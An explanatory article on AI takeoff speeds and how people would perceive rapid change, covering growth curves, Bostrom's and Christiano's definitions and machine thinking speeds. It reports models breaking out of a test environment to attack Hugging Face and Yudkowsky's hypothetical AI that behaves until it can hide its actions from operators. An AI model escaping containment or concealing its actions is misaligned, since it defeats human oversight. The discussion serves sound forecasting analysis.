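# How People Experience and Judge the Pace of Very Rapid Technological Change

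## What pace means and what a takeoff is

The pace of technological change is the speed at which new tools alter what people can do, how they work and how their institutions run. Economists measure it, psychologists study how people perceive it, and historians compare it across periods. Much of the current interest comes from a forecast about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers expect machines of roughly human ability to be followed within a few years, or even a few days, by superintelligence, meaning machines far beyond human ability. They call this transition a takeoff. The word "pace" covers both what the machines do and how people perceive speed, and both affect how sudden a takeoff would seem to the people living through it.

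### Three senses of pace

In a hypothetical two-year transition, AI systems go from doing a twentieth of a country's office work to doing nearly all of it. An engineer at one of the companies involved records the longest task her systems can finish without help. Its length doubles every three months, so after eight doublings it is 256 times as long as at the start. An insurance claims clerk remembers that hardly anything happened in the first year. In the second, his job changed four times and then disappeared, and that year seemed to him to last longer than the five before it. Fifty years later, a historian writes that this was the most abrupt change in the country's economic history and that anyone could have predicted it.

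The engineer reports a measured rate, which is how much a stated quantity changes per unit of calendar time. The clerk's remark about his second year describes felt duration, which is how long a period seems to have lasted to someone who lived through it. The historian gives a judged pace, which is an assessment of speed against a standard, in this case the country's earlier history. All of these accounts can be accurate at once.

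Calling a change fast or slow means little unless the speaker names the standard. If the engineer had expected a doubling every two months, which would have produced a 4,096-fold rise over the two years, she would call the transition slower than expected. The clerk, who judges by the time he needs to retrain, would call the same transition too fast, even if he and the engineer agreed on every fact about the machines. The historian's claim that anyone could have seen it coming deserves some suspicion because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was.

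The measured rate also depends on the quantity measured, so anyone who says the transition was fast has to say which quantity they mean. Over the same two years, the engineer's figure rose 256-fold, the machines' share of office work rose less than twentyfold, and national output might have grown by a third.

### Growth curves and jumps

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time, the calendar time it takes to double, is constant. If a quantity starts at x₀ and doubles every T years, its value after t years is x₀ × 2^(t/T). An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years, and again in the next 23. The amount it adds each year rises while the percentage stays the same, so one person can say the economy is accelerating and another that it is growing steadily. The constant percentage is also the basis for the view that exponential growth looks the same from every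 point on the curve.

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the quantity approaches infinity at a finite date. The simplest case is x = C / (D − t), where C is a constant and D is that date. Here x doubles whenever the time left before D halves. With 32 years left, the first doubling takes 16 years, the next takes 8, then 4, then 2, then 1, and so infinitely many doublings fit within the 32 years. Exponential growth with a constant 16-year doubling time would only quadruple x over the same period. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic trend has to break before it reaches its date, but the formula can't be used to predict when.

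Such a curve is worth taking seriously for AI because AI systems can help build their successors, which creates a feedback loop. The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, about the researcher Tom Davidson's work, supposes that programming assistants do 1 percent of the work of creating a new AI. A more advanced system might do 5 or 50 percent, and one that can do anything humans do could do all of it, faster than people and in millions of copies. If each generation of systems shortens the time needed to build the next, doubling times shrink.

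Speed is separate from smoothness. Change is continuous when the measured quantity makes no jumps, so even a quantity that doubles every day can be continuous. A discontinuity is a jump well beyond what the earlier trend predicted, though it may be too small to affect anyone's life. For example, if a machine's performance had improved by 2 percent a year and then improved by 22 percent overnight, the overnight gain would be a discontinuity because it equals ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

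Whether a change counts as continuous also depends on which quantity is measured. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published exchange between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that the Go-playing program AlphaGo broke the trend in Go performance even though its techniques added only a little to earlier AI technology. He also observed that an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, there was a pile there that was almost critical. He argued that somebody will always be able to find precursors in a technology's history, and that physically continuous events may still not look smooth to people. This is a fair warning about retrospective accounts such as the historian's, but it does not establish how often technologies behave this way. Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the largest exception to a generally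 gradual record.

### Vinge and Bostrom: how long a takeoff lasts

The novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea of a technological singularity, the point at which creativity and intellect surpass those of present-day humans. In a talk, Vinge (2005) distinguished two ways of passing through it. A soft takeoff takes years, and people might dispute exactly when it began and ended. A hard takeoff happens in a very short time, perhaps less than 100 hours, and without obvious precursors. He compared its onset to that of an avalanche or an earthquake and thought it quite possibly beyond any rational planning.

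Vinge's hard takeoff combines a 100-hour transition with a lack of obvious precursors, but either could occur without the other. A four-day transition could follow ten years of plain warnings, or a three-year transition could begin without anyone recognising it. Duration can be measured, whereas whether a precursor is obvious depends on the observer, so his definition already contains a claim about what people would notice.

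Most later writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification of takeoffs by duration. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defines a takeoff as beginning when a machine roughly matches a representative human adult who has access to the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellectual capability of contemporary humanity. He fixes the human baseline at its 2014 level, so later improvements in people's abilities do not change the starting point. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The imagined two-year transition would be moderate if it ran between those same two points.

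Cotton-Barratt and Ord put the boundaries elsewhere. They say a fast takeoff might take months, weeks or days, and a slow one years or decades. A six-month takeoff is therefore fast in their terms but moderate in Bostrom's, so two people can expect the same takeoff and disagree about whether to call it fast.

Bostrom's classes of takeoff differ in what people would have time to do. In a slow takeoff, governments could try different approaches one after another, universities could train new experts, and nations that feared an arms race could negotiate treaties and design ways to enforce them. In a moderate takeoff, nobody would have time to build new political systems or security protocols, but people could apply existing ones. Developments might also be known only to a small group of insiders. In a fast takeoff, the outcome would depend entirely on earlier preparations. "Nobody need even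 notice anything unusual before the game is already lost," Bostrom writes. Even at the slowest end of the fast range, he allows only simple or pre-planned actions, comparable to opening the briefcase that carries a president's nuclear codes.

The definition is thus useful partly because it reflects how quickly people can respond. If states could conclude and enforce a treaty in an afternoon, a three-week takeoff would leave room for diplomacy, and the line between fast and moderate would have to move. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide written for an online reading group on the book, likewise describes the three scenarios as differing in which responses are feasible. Placing the lines well requires records of how long people and institutions have taken to act.

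A slower takeoff would give people more time to respond, but they might not use it. The forum post *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that people would probably halt a project that posed a clear risk of fast takeoff, whereas researchers in a slow takeoff might take each small step without reassessing the risk. The post bases this guess on a few examples, and also gives the opposing argument that a slow takeoff would let people study weaker systems before dangerous ones exist.

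Bostrom does not think a slow takeoff is likely. He expresses the rate of change in a system's intelligence as optimisation power (the skilled effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement). He expects effort to rise once machines reach human level, because they will attract investment and begin to do the work themselves, and he expects resistance to be low at that point. He concedes that no change this large has ever happened at moderate or fast speed, since the Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the book, calls this argument one of the book's most controversial and finds it unconvincing. It objects that a rise in effort is common in technology and falls far short of a single project rivalling the rest of the world in the inputs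 it can bring to its own improvement.

### Christiano's test by doublings of world output

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, shifted attention from the period after human-level AI to the period before it. He defines a slow takeoff as a prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. In a fast takeoff, growth might jump from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without a period of 30 percent growth in between.

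He reasons that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. A companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, describes what this implies for people at the time. He pictures the most powerful systems arriving in a world where everything is "already going crazy". He thinks his opponents picture a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage.

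The label "slow" is misleading in its everyday sense. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists successive doublings of world output since the year 0, using estimates assembled by the economist Brad DeLong that Christiano believes are roughly right. The growth rates below are calculated from his rounded doubling times.

| Doubling of world output | Time taken (years) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
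| Ending in 1000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| Ending in 1570 | 600 | 0.12% |
| Ending in 1765 | 200 | 0.35% |
| Ending in 1860 | 100 | 0.7% |
| Ending in 1900 | 40 | 1.7% |
| Ending in 1940 | 40 | 1.7% |
| Ending in 1960 | 20 | 3.5% |
| Ending in 1975 | 15 | 4.7% |
| Ending in 1995 | 20 | 3.5% |
| "Slow takeoff" | 4 | 19% |
| First one-year doubling | 1 | 100% |

The series looks roughly hyperbolic up to 1975, after which doubling times lengthen again. The fastest doubling on the list took 15 years. A slow takeoff would need a doubling in four years, nearly four times as fast as any the world economy as a whole has had. Even a slow takeoff may leave little time after that doubling. The hyperbolic curve with doublings of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years passes Christiano's test for slowness because the four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling, but the gap between them is only two years.

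Economic growth may have sped up once before as sharply, relative to its earlier pace, as it would in a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo, in an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, looked for past periods in which output doubled without having first doubled over a span four times as long. The beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, may be one. Records are sparse, but it seems unlikely that output had doubled within the preceding 24,000 years. The three centuries after 1300 nearly qualify, but output had already doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. These changes took centuries or millennia, so they are not precedents for the speed of a fast takeoff.

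World output may also be the wrong measure of a takeoff. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. AI can improve steadily for years while its part remains too small to move the total. By the time it does, AI is close to transforming everything, so gradual technical progress appears as a sudden change in the economic statistics. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until AI killed everyone within seconds, in which case the statistics would never show a takeoff.

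Davidson's report for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving instead measures takeoff by capability, as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that could automate all of them. This leaves out the delay between AI being able to do a task and firms using it for that task. But the delay is a large part of what people outside the laboratories would experience, so a takeoff that is short on Davidson's measure could still reach the insurance clerk slowly.

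### What evidence there is

Nobody has observed a takeoff to superintelligence, so all evidence about how one would appear is indirect. Growth records are relevant to the measured rate and how it would look from inside, as are arguments about the shape of growth curves or about minds that run at different speeds. Studies of how people remember busy and uneventful periods are relevant to felt duration. Evidence about judged pace comes from experiments in which people extrapolate growth or try to notice gradual change, surveys, letters and memoirs from earlier transitions, and what people have said about AI since 2023. Recorded response times show how much anyone could get done while the change was under way.

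These sources have different weaknesses. An experiment may last only an hour, and its participants may lose nothing by being wrong. People had decades to adjust to the Industrial Revolution. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the think tank Forethought, predicts that AI will force decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to make them, and no earlier transition provides direct evidence of how institutions would cope with that.

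Forecasts of a takeoff have no track record to check them against. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that forecasters disagree about, among other things, how fast capabilities will improve, and that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes to calibrate its methods. They warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and recommend monitoring that can detect abrupt changes as well as extrapolate trends.

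## Would a rapid transition look like a jump to those inside it?

*The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, argues that people cannot perceive a technological singularity while they are living through it. Kelly reposted the essay in 2026 because he thought people were still mistaking ordinary acceleration for an approaching break. He expects life over the coming century to seem ordinary while something new develops, until people slowly notice that they have had new tools for some time. He argues that only people who have already reached the new level can see the shift.

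The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) expects nearly the opposite in *The Singularity Is Near*, the book Kelly was criticising. He forecasts that growth will stay finite but become so extreme that it will seem to "rupture the fabric of human history" to biological humans who have not enhanced themselves. Elsewhere, Kurzweil places the singularity at the point where unenhanced human intelligence can no longer follow technical progress, and dates it to 2045.

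Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, offered a third view in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He writes that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it is one smooth curve. He expects living through it to feel impressive but manageable, because amazement wears off. In his example, people who marvelled that a machine could write a beautiful paragraph soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. Altman has a commercial interest in a calm forecast, but anyone can check his claim about the curve.

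All of them think the underlying change is continuous, but they disagree about what someone living through it would see. Arithmetic can settle part of this.

### Why an exponential looks the same from every date

If a quantity doubles every T years, next year's level divided by this year's is

x(t + 1) / x(t) = 2^(1/T).

The ratio does not depend on the date t. Over any interval of s years it is 2^(s/T), whatever the starting date. Someone who sets today's level at 1 and draws the curve in both directions will therefore draw the same curve on any date.

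Altman's description follows from this. Suppose the quantity doubles every year and stands at 1 today. It was 1/32 five years ago and will be 32 in five years. The past five years added 31/32 and the next five will add 31, which is 32 times as much. On a chart with a linear scale, the past looks flat and the future looks nearly vertical. Five years later, the stretch that looked steep will look flat, and the following five years will look steep. Kelly's essay includes charts by Philip Winston that show this by extending a curve ten years at a time. Kelly concludes that the singularity is a mirage that travels with the observer. The blog post *The event horizon is near* makes a similar comparison to a black hole, whose horizon always appears further down to someone falling towards it.

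Kelly and Altman are therefore right about exponential growth if people judge change by proportions, but often they don't. Kurzweil (2006) accepts in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but he compares two periods of the internet's growth. When its forerunner, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three more doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million and affected far more people. The proportional growth was the same, but the world's population had not grown a thousandfold along with the network, so the later doublings affected a larger share of it.

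Kurzweil's book has a parable about the same effect. The owner of a lake sees lily pads covering less than 1 percent of the water, goes on holiday for a few weeks, and returns to find that seven doublings have covered the whole lake and killed his fish. The growth rate never changed, and the day the lilies covered the lake stood out because of the lake's size. Kurzweil also writes of a "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. An exponential curve has no such bend, so where the knee seems to lie depends on the scale of the chart or on how much growth a person needs to see before paying attention.

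Kelly's essay contains a slip about charts. He writes that exponential growth forms a straight line on a log-log chart, which has logarithmic scales on both axes. In fact it is straight on a semi-log chart, where the quantity has a logarithmic scale and time runs evenly:

log x = log x₀ + (t/T) × log 2.

The log-log chart he discusses is one of Kurzweil's. It plots the gap between major events in the history of life and technology against how long ago they happened, and shows a nearly straight line running towards the present. A line like this heads towards the present because of how the chart is built, since a logarithmic scale of years before the present never reaches zero.

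Kelly says the same chart drawn in 1800 would have pointed to 1800. He is largely right, because the chart uses a logarithmic scale for years before the present. An event 10,000 years before 2000 is 9,800 years before 1800, which is almost the same point on that scale, and older events move even less. Only the last few centuries would look different. This is true whether or not growth is exponential. Kurzweil agrees that nobody should extend this chart to find a date. He accepts extending a straight line only when the time axis is linear and something can sustain the growth.

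The choice of axis affects present-day impressions of AI too. The research institute Epoch combines scores from many tests into a capabilities index, which has risen in a nearly straight line. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, and its curve gets steeper over time. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that these are essentially the same picture with a different vertical scale, and that one unit doesn't reliably stand for the same amount of ability on either scale. If ability were proportional to task length, the step from the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor 4.6 would exceed all the progress before it. One person can therefore see explosive progress in AI where another sees slow, steady improvement, and neither chart can show which of them is right.

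### When the doublings get shorter

Neither Kurzweil nor Altman forecasts growth with a constant doubling time. Kurzweil writes that he often finds the rate of exponential growth itself growing exponentially. Altman expects progress to keep accelerating, and considers what would follow if AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month. This weakens his reassurance, because a curve with shrinking doubling times can be smooth but does not look the same from every date.

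The difference is clearest in hyperbolic growth, x = C / (D − t). If r years remain before the limit D, growth over the past year was 1/r and growth over the coming year will be 1/(r − 1).

| Years left | Time the next doubling takes | Growth over the past year | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 years | 12.5% | 14% |
| 4 | 2 years | 25% | 33% |
| 2 | 1 year | 50% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 9 months | 67% | 200% |
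| 1 | 6 months | 100% | no finite value |

Eight years from the limit, an observer who expects next year's growth to match last year's is wrong by less than two percentage points. Two years from the limit, the same observer expects 50 percent growth, but the actual figure is 100 percent. With one year left, the formula gives no finite growth rate for the coming year. The curve has no jump, yet a sensible forecasting method goes from almost exact to useless within seven years.

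Observers also need time to act. Response time is the time from an event to a person's or institution's first effective action on it. From eight years out, successive doublings take 4 years, 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months. An institution with a response time of one year could make four attempts in succession during the first doubling, two during the second and one during the third. It would fall behind at the fourth, which would end before the institution's first action took effect. If it cut its response time to a month, it would instead fall behind at the seventh doubling, which begins only ten and a half months after the fourth begins.

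If growth is exponential at a constant rate, there is no date when it begins to outpace an institution's ability to respond. If an institution needs a year to act and each doubling takes two years, it can act within every doubling, although each one is larger in absolute terms. If doublings take four months, three pass during every response, from the beginning.

This gives Kurzweil's remark about unenhanced humans a definite meaning. Observers would experience a rupture when the doubling time drops below their own response time, so a slow ministry would experience it before a fast trading firm.

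### Neurons, cavemen and sleepers

Kelly's most important argument is that a lower level of organisation cannot perceive a higher one while the higher one is forming. He writes that the path from a few neurons to an alert mind would seem to a neuron like a smooth gathering of more neurons. He argues that language also arrived without its speakers noticing. He retells a friend's joke in which a caveman sitting around a fire 100,000 years ago announces that they are all talking, and says the scene could never have happened. The technology investor Esther Dyson suggested to him a comparison with waking up, since a dreamer does not know that waking is possible.

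A neuron perceives nothing, so the fact that it doesn't notice a mind is no evidence about whether people would notice a rapid transition. People keep records and can compare this year with last year.

The language analogy has a different weakness. If language took many generations to develop, each child learned to speak much as its parents did, and that slowness alone explains why nobody noticed the change. By contrast, every adult would remember the time before a transition that lasted two or three years. The cavemen also had no idea of talking before they could talk, whereas people have been writing about superintelligent machines and proposing dates for them for decades. Dyson's sleeper may not foresee waking, but he knows moments later that he has woken, which suggests much quicker recognition than Kelly expects.

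The essay *the future will be weirder than that* offers a closer comparison, a thought experiment that squeezes the industrial era into one year of an ordinary worker's life. The telegraph arrives in March, the telephone in July and electric light in August. The worker also sees a car in August and hears that it will make horses obsolete, but months later there are still plenty of horses. In November the Wright brothers fly. The story is fiction and doesn't show how real people would react, but it suggests that the worker would notice such rapid change and could easily misjudge which changes were nearly complete.

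Kelly's narrower claim survives these objections. He grants that things will speed up, but says the speed will hide the real change, which is in the rules of the game. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a dispute from July 2026 and concludes that the episode shows how hard it may be to recognise a singularity. Altman told a podcast that humanity was now in the singularity, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech disagreed, because the AI had not set its own goals or sustained itself.

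Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, also reject Altman's claim. They say a singularity requires a system that improves itself, and that a trained model's internal settings stay fixed while it runs. They accept that models help to produce training data and code, within a process that people start. A year earlier, Altman had similarly distinguished such help from an AI rewriting its own code, calling the help "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The two sides therefore agree on what the machines do here but disagree on whether it counts as a singularity, which closer observation would not resolve without an agreed test.

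A reader of Kelly's 2026 repost raised a further objection, that phase transitions are not about the rate of change. The rules by which the parts of a system coordinate can shift abruptly while the underlying variable changes continuously, and rescaling a chart does not remove such a shift. For example, water that cools by only a degree an hour still turns to ice at a single temperature. Kelly conceded the point, replying that he had conflated the phase transition with the explosion of intelligence that might lead to it, and that a phase transition could come "any day now". This concession limits his chart argument to rates of change and does not settle whether people would notice the new rules.

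In *Peri-Singular*, the writer Mark Pesce argues that such transitions are gradual. He thinks a change seems to happen in the blink of an eye only because observations are too far apart. For example, extinctions that look nearly instantaneous in the geological record took tens of thousands to millions of years. He adds that a phase transition seems sudden only because all the preparation for it is already complete. Even so, a person who could not see the preparation would still be surprised.

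### Steady progress and sudden replacement

In his 2025 talk *Horses*, Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argues that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly. By his account, steam engines appeared around 1700 and improved by about 20 percent a decade for two centuries. For the first 120 years, this made no difference to horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared.

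His figures are rough, but at 20 percent a decade, engines would have improved about 66-fold between 1700 and 1930, and then by only 44 percent during the two decades when the number of horses collapsed. Most of the technical progress therefore came before the collapse. The collapse looks abrupt to a historian studying three centuries. But a fall of 90 percent over twenty years is about 11 percent a year, so a farmer at the time would have seen roughly one horse in nine disappear each year.

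Chess is a more exact example of this mechanism. Competitive chess uses Elo ratings, and a player rated d points below an opponent can expect a score of 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) per game, where a draw counts as half a point. Jones says chess computers gained 50 points a year. Against a fixed human opponent, a machine improving at that rate would score 0.3 percent twenty years before drawing level, 5 percent ten years before, 19 percent five years before and 81 percent five years after. Its score would rise by about 5 percentage points in the first of those decades and by 62 in the decade centred on equality. Zhao, in *step changes from steady progress*, describes this as an S-curve and points out that people on the flat part assume they have as much time left as the machine took to get close, when only the short crossing from below human level to above it remains.

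Jones's dates oversimplify the change. He says a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90 percent ten years later. By the Elo formula, a swing that large would take about fifteen years if computers gained 50 points a year. The date when computers overtook humans also depends on which machine plays which human. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, five years after he had, by Kurzweil's account, scorned the state of computer chess.

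Jones then described his own work at Anthropic. In 2024, he and other long-serving colleagues answered about 4,000 questions a month from new staff. In December, the company's model, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was getting 80 percent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. This was only part of his job, and the company was unusually ready to use its own product. But even though he worked alongside the people building Claude, he saw this part of his job change in only half a year.

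The same thing can happen to a whole job. Suppose the longest task an AI system can reliably finish doubles in length every four months, starting at one hour. The system can handle four-hour tasks after 8 months, 16-hour tasks after 16 months, and 40-hour tasks after about 21 months. If the job requires someone who can do tasks of every length up to a full 40-hour week, and the employer cannot divide it, the worker keeps the whole job until the twenty-second month and then loses it. If the employer can hand the short tasks to the AI separately, the job changes gradually over the same period. The AI improves at the same rate in both cases, so how abrupt the change seems to the worker depends on how the employer has organised the work.

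### Smooth change can still be too steep

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky disputes Christiano's assumption that an AI slightly weaker than a very powerful one would have nearly as large an effect. He gives the example of a nuclear pile just short of critical, which has almost the same design as a critical pile but a far smaller effect.

In a nuclear pile, each fission leads on average to k further fissions. Over a thousand generations, a chain that starts with a thousand fissions dies out if k is 0.99 but grows about 21,000-fold if k is 1.01. Someone who tracked k would see a small, smooth rise, while someone who measured only the energy would see almost none and then a large amount.

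Yudkowsky gives other examples of thresholds. The Wright brothers did not reach the Flyer through prototypes that flew at a fraction of its speed. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, did not replace existing methods, but AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing them. He also describes a threshold that depends on incentives. An AI that could hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions would do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it, but it might act once it could hide everything. A small gain in ability would then completely change its behaviour, and the operators would have seen no partial version beforehand. Thresholds can also delay effects. He says that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little while approval takes most of the time.

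Christiano answers that a quantity tends to rise smoothly when developers are deliberately trying to increase it, but can leap when nobody is. He considers the leap from chimpanzees to humans weak evidence about AI because evolution did not select apes for usefulness, while companies build AI to be useful and can sell it at every stage. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance that treats smoothness as the default. The engines in Jones's talk are compatible with both positions. Engineers made engines steadily more useful and found buyers long before 1930, yet engines still replaced horses abruptly. Christiano's argument is strongest for the total value of AI and gives much less reason to expect gradual change in any one occupation.

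Even if Christiano is right that the transition will be smooth, it may be too fast for people to manage. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. He is discussing Davidson's model, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of the economy's work to all of it in about three years, and clearly superhuman AI follows within another year. If the change were spread evenly over the three years, more than 2 percent of the economy's work would become automatable every month. The three-year estimate is uncertain because many of the model's sixteen main parameters are guesses.

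### What laboratory staff and outsiders would see

The same takeoff can look different to people in different positions. AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra illustrates this in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence with a scenario in which, in 2028, AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

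On the fast-takeoff view, AI systems spend months improving AI software while physical technology barely changes. Then, within months, weeks or even days, they produce technologies that would have taken people centuries to develop. Cotra notes that a graph of the systems' cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029. She thinks a graph of physical technology better shows how the takeoff will feel to people outside AI companies. Staff who test each new system would see rapid improvement for three years, while everyone else would see little change until the end.

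Outsiders would get more warning under her slow-takeoff view. In that view, the feedback loop requires automating the physical work behind AI as well as the research, so physical signs appear before AI can fully replace scientists. Going from automated science to an unrecognisable world still takes only a few years. Whether outsiders see a later and sharper change than insiders depends partly on whether AI can improve itself through software alone.

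The answer also depends on whether people look at their own lives or at national statistics. Suppose again that the length of task AI can finish doubles every four months, and that the longest task a job requires ranges from one hour to 1,024 hours, with a country's jobs spread evenly across those ten doublings. About 2.5 percent of jobs would come within AI's reach each month for 40 months. A statistician would plot a steady line, while each worker would be safe for a long time and then abruptly lose their job. If firms adopted the systems at different times, the job losses would come later and the line would be smoother, but each loss would be just as sudden.

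Developers affect how sudden progress looks to outsiders by choosing when to release models. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* gives the hypothetical example of a company that already has a much stronger model than any on sale. If it released that model on one day in January 2027, customers would see one large jump. If it instead put out a hundred small upgrades over the preceding months, they would see a series of small steps to the same final ability.

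Many people also use older systems without knowing it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that ChatGPT's voice mode, which people might expect to use OpenAI's best model, runs on a much weaker one whose knowledge stops in April 2024. He was responding to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who sees a growing gap in how people understand AI, depending on which products they use and for what. Someone who knows AI only through voice mode and then tries a current model will see about two years of progress at once.

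## The argument from different speeds of thought and action

Rapid change can outpace its observers because each doubling takes less time than the last, and also because the minds producing the change work faster than the people watching it. The second argument is that machines may come to think many times faster than humans, while human perception, deliberation and institutions would stay at roughly their present speed. A greater number of consequential events would then happen in the time people need for one decision. If there were enough of them, people could no longer influence individual events and would only learn the results.

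If λ important events happen each week and a decision takes D weeks, then λ × D events happen while people decide. A regulator that takes ten weeks over each ruling, in an industry with one important event every ten weeks, faces one event per ruling. If events become ten times as frequent and rulings take as long as before, it faces ten. The argument therefore depends on λ rising with the speed of machine thought, which its critics dispute.

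### What a speed-up means for a one-week decision

The best-known extreme case comes from Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008; draft 2006), which imagines a mind running a million times faster than a human one. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this mind would get through a subjective year in about 31 seconds. A subjective year here means the amount of thinking a person does in a year, not a felt duration, so it doesn't assume that the machine feels anything.

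The same arithmetic works for any speed-up. A mind that runs s times as fast as a human one does s weeks of thinking in a calendar week.

| Speed-up | Calendar time per subjective year | Subjective time during a one-week decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 10 weeks |
| 60 | 6 days | 14 months |
| 100 | 3.65 days | 1.9 years |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 19 years |
| 1,000,000 | 31.5 seconds | 19,000 years |

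Suppose a committee meets to consider whether a company may release a product, and decides a week later. If the company's AI systems think 10 times as fast as people, they have the equivalent of ten weeks to think before the decision, which is long enough to redesign the product around the questions raised at the meeting. The committee could keep up by asking for an update before it votes. At 100 times, the systems have nearly two years. They may have dropped the product and designed its replacement, so the committee could be ruling on a product the company no longer plans to sell. At a million times, they have more time than has passed since farming began.

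These figures understate the gap because people work only part of the week. An office worker spends about 40 of the week's 168 hours at work, so a machine that ran nonstop at ten times human speed would do about 42 weeks of office work for every week the committee worked.

The millionfold figure comes from comparing neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second, with computer chips, which run through billions of cycles a second. The essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* assumes that a brain-like machine would need about a thousand cycles per thought, and so also arrives at a factor of a million. To such a machine, a person walking to work would seem to cover about 12 centimetres a day. The essay compares this to watching grass grow, though grass grows much more slowly. The millionfold figure is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast, since a large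 AI model needs an enormous number of operations for each thought and its chips have to shed the heat.

Thinking faster is also different from thinking better. Vinge, who expected machines to surpass people in both, asked in 1993 whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. The argument from speed does not depend on the answer, because it applies even to machines no cleverer than the committee.

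### Slow-motion people and fast emulations

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, uses a slow-motion film to show how people might look to a much faster mind. The camera moves past passengers waiting on a station platform, who look almost like statues. Critch says that transistors can fire about ten million times faster than brain cells, so digital minds might eventually see people much as people see plants or rocks. He described the film as slowed about 100-fold, but one viewer calculated from the frame rates that it was slowed 26-fold. If so, people seem nearly motionless at a speed-up far below the one Critch was illustrating.

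Critch tried the argument on about 30 people and showed the film to half of them. He thought those who saw it spent considerably more time thinking of their own ways things could go wrong. This was an informal impression of how persuasive the film is. Some viewers objected that the film could mislead, because a machine that thinks 100 times faster cannot make a drone fly 100 times faster. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the drone would need about 10,000 times as much.

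In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson works out what a society of fast minds might be like. Its members are ems, human brains that have been scanned and simulated on computers. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so employers would choose speeds to suit the work. The typical em is a "kilo-em", running at 1,000 times human speed. Managers and programmers run fast, and faster ems have higher status. Humans live comfortably but have only a marginal role in em society.

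To a kilo-em, the physical world is large and slow. An hour's journey across a city would feel like six weeks. Two kilo-ems who want to meet in virtual reality without noticeable delays must be within 15 kilometres of each other. At that distance, light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to make the round trip, which a kilo-em would experience as a tenth of a second.

Hanson estimates that the em economy would double every few weeks. If a doubling takes three weeks, a human would see about 17 of them in a year. A kilo-em would wait 57 subjective years for each one, longer than any doubling of world output in the twentieth century took. The measured rate is the same for both, but the human would probably judge it impossibly fast while the kilo-em might find it sluggish. But Hanson expects that ems slower than kilo-ems would see their jobs change before their careers end.

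However, Hanson lists the idea that fast thought causes this growth among the "myths" about economic growth. He bases his estimate of a few weeks on how long factories now take to produce their own mass in goods and on the historical trend in growth rates. Growth speeds up mainly because factories can make new workers as quickly as they make other equipment. Manufacturing therefore sets much of the pace, even in a world where most minds run at a thousand times human speed.

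Hanson also estimates that the slowest emulations would run at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, according to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*. At a millionth, a century of human history would go by in 53 minutes of thought. Humans would be just as slow compared with Yudkowsky's machine.

### A century in a decade

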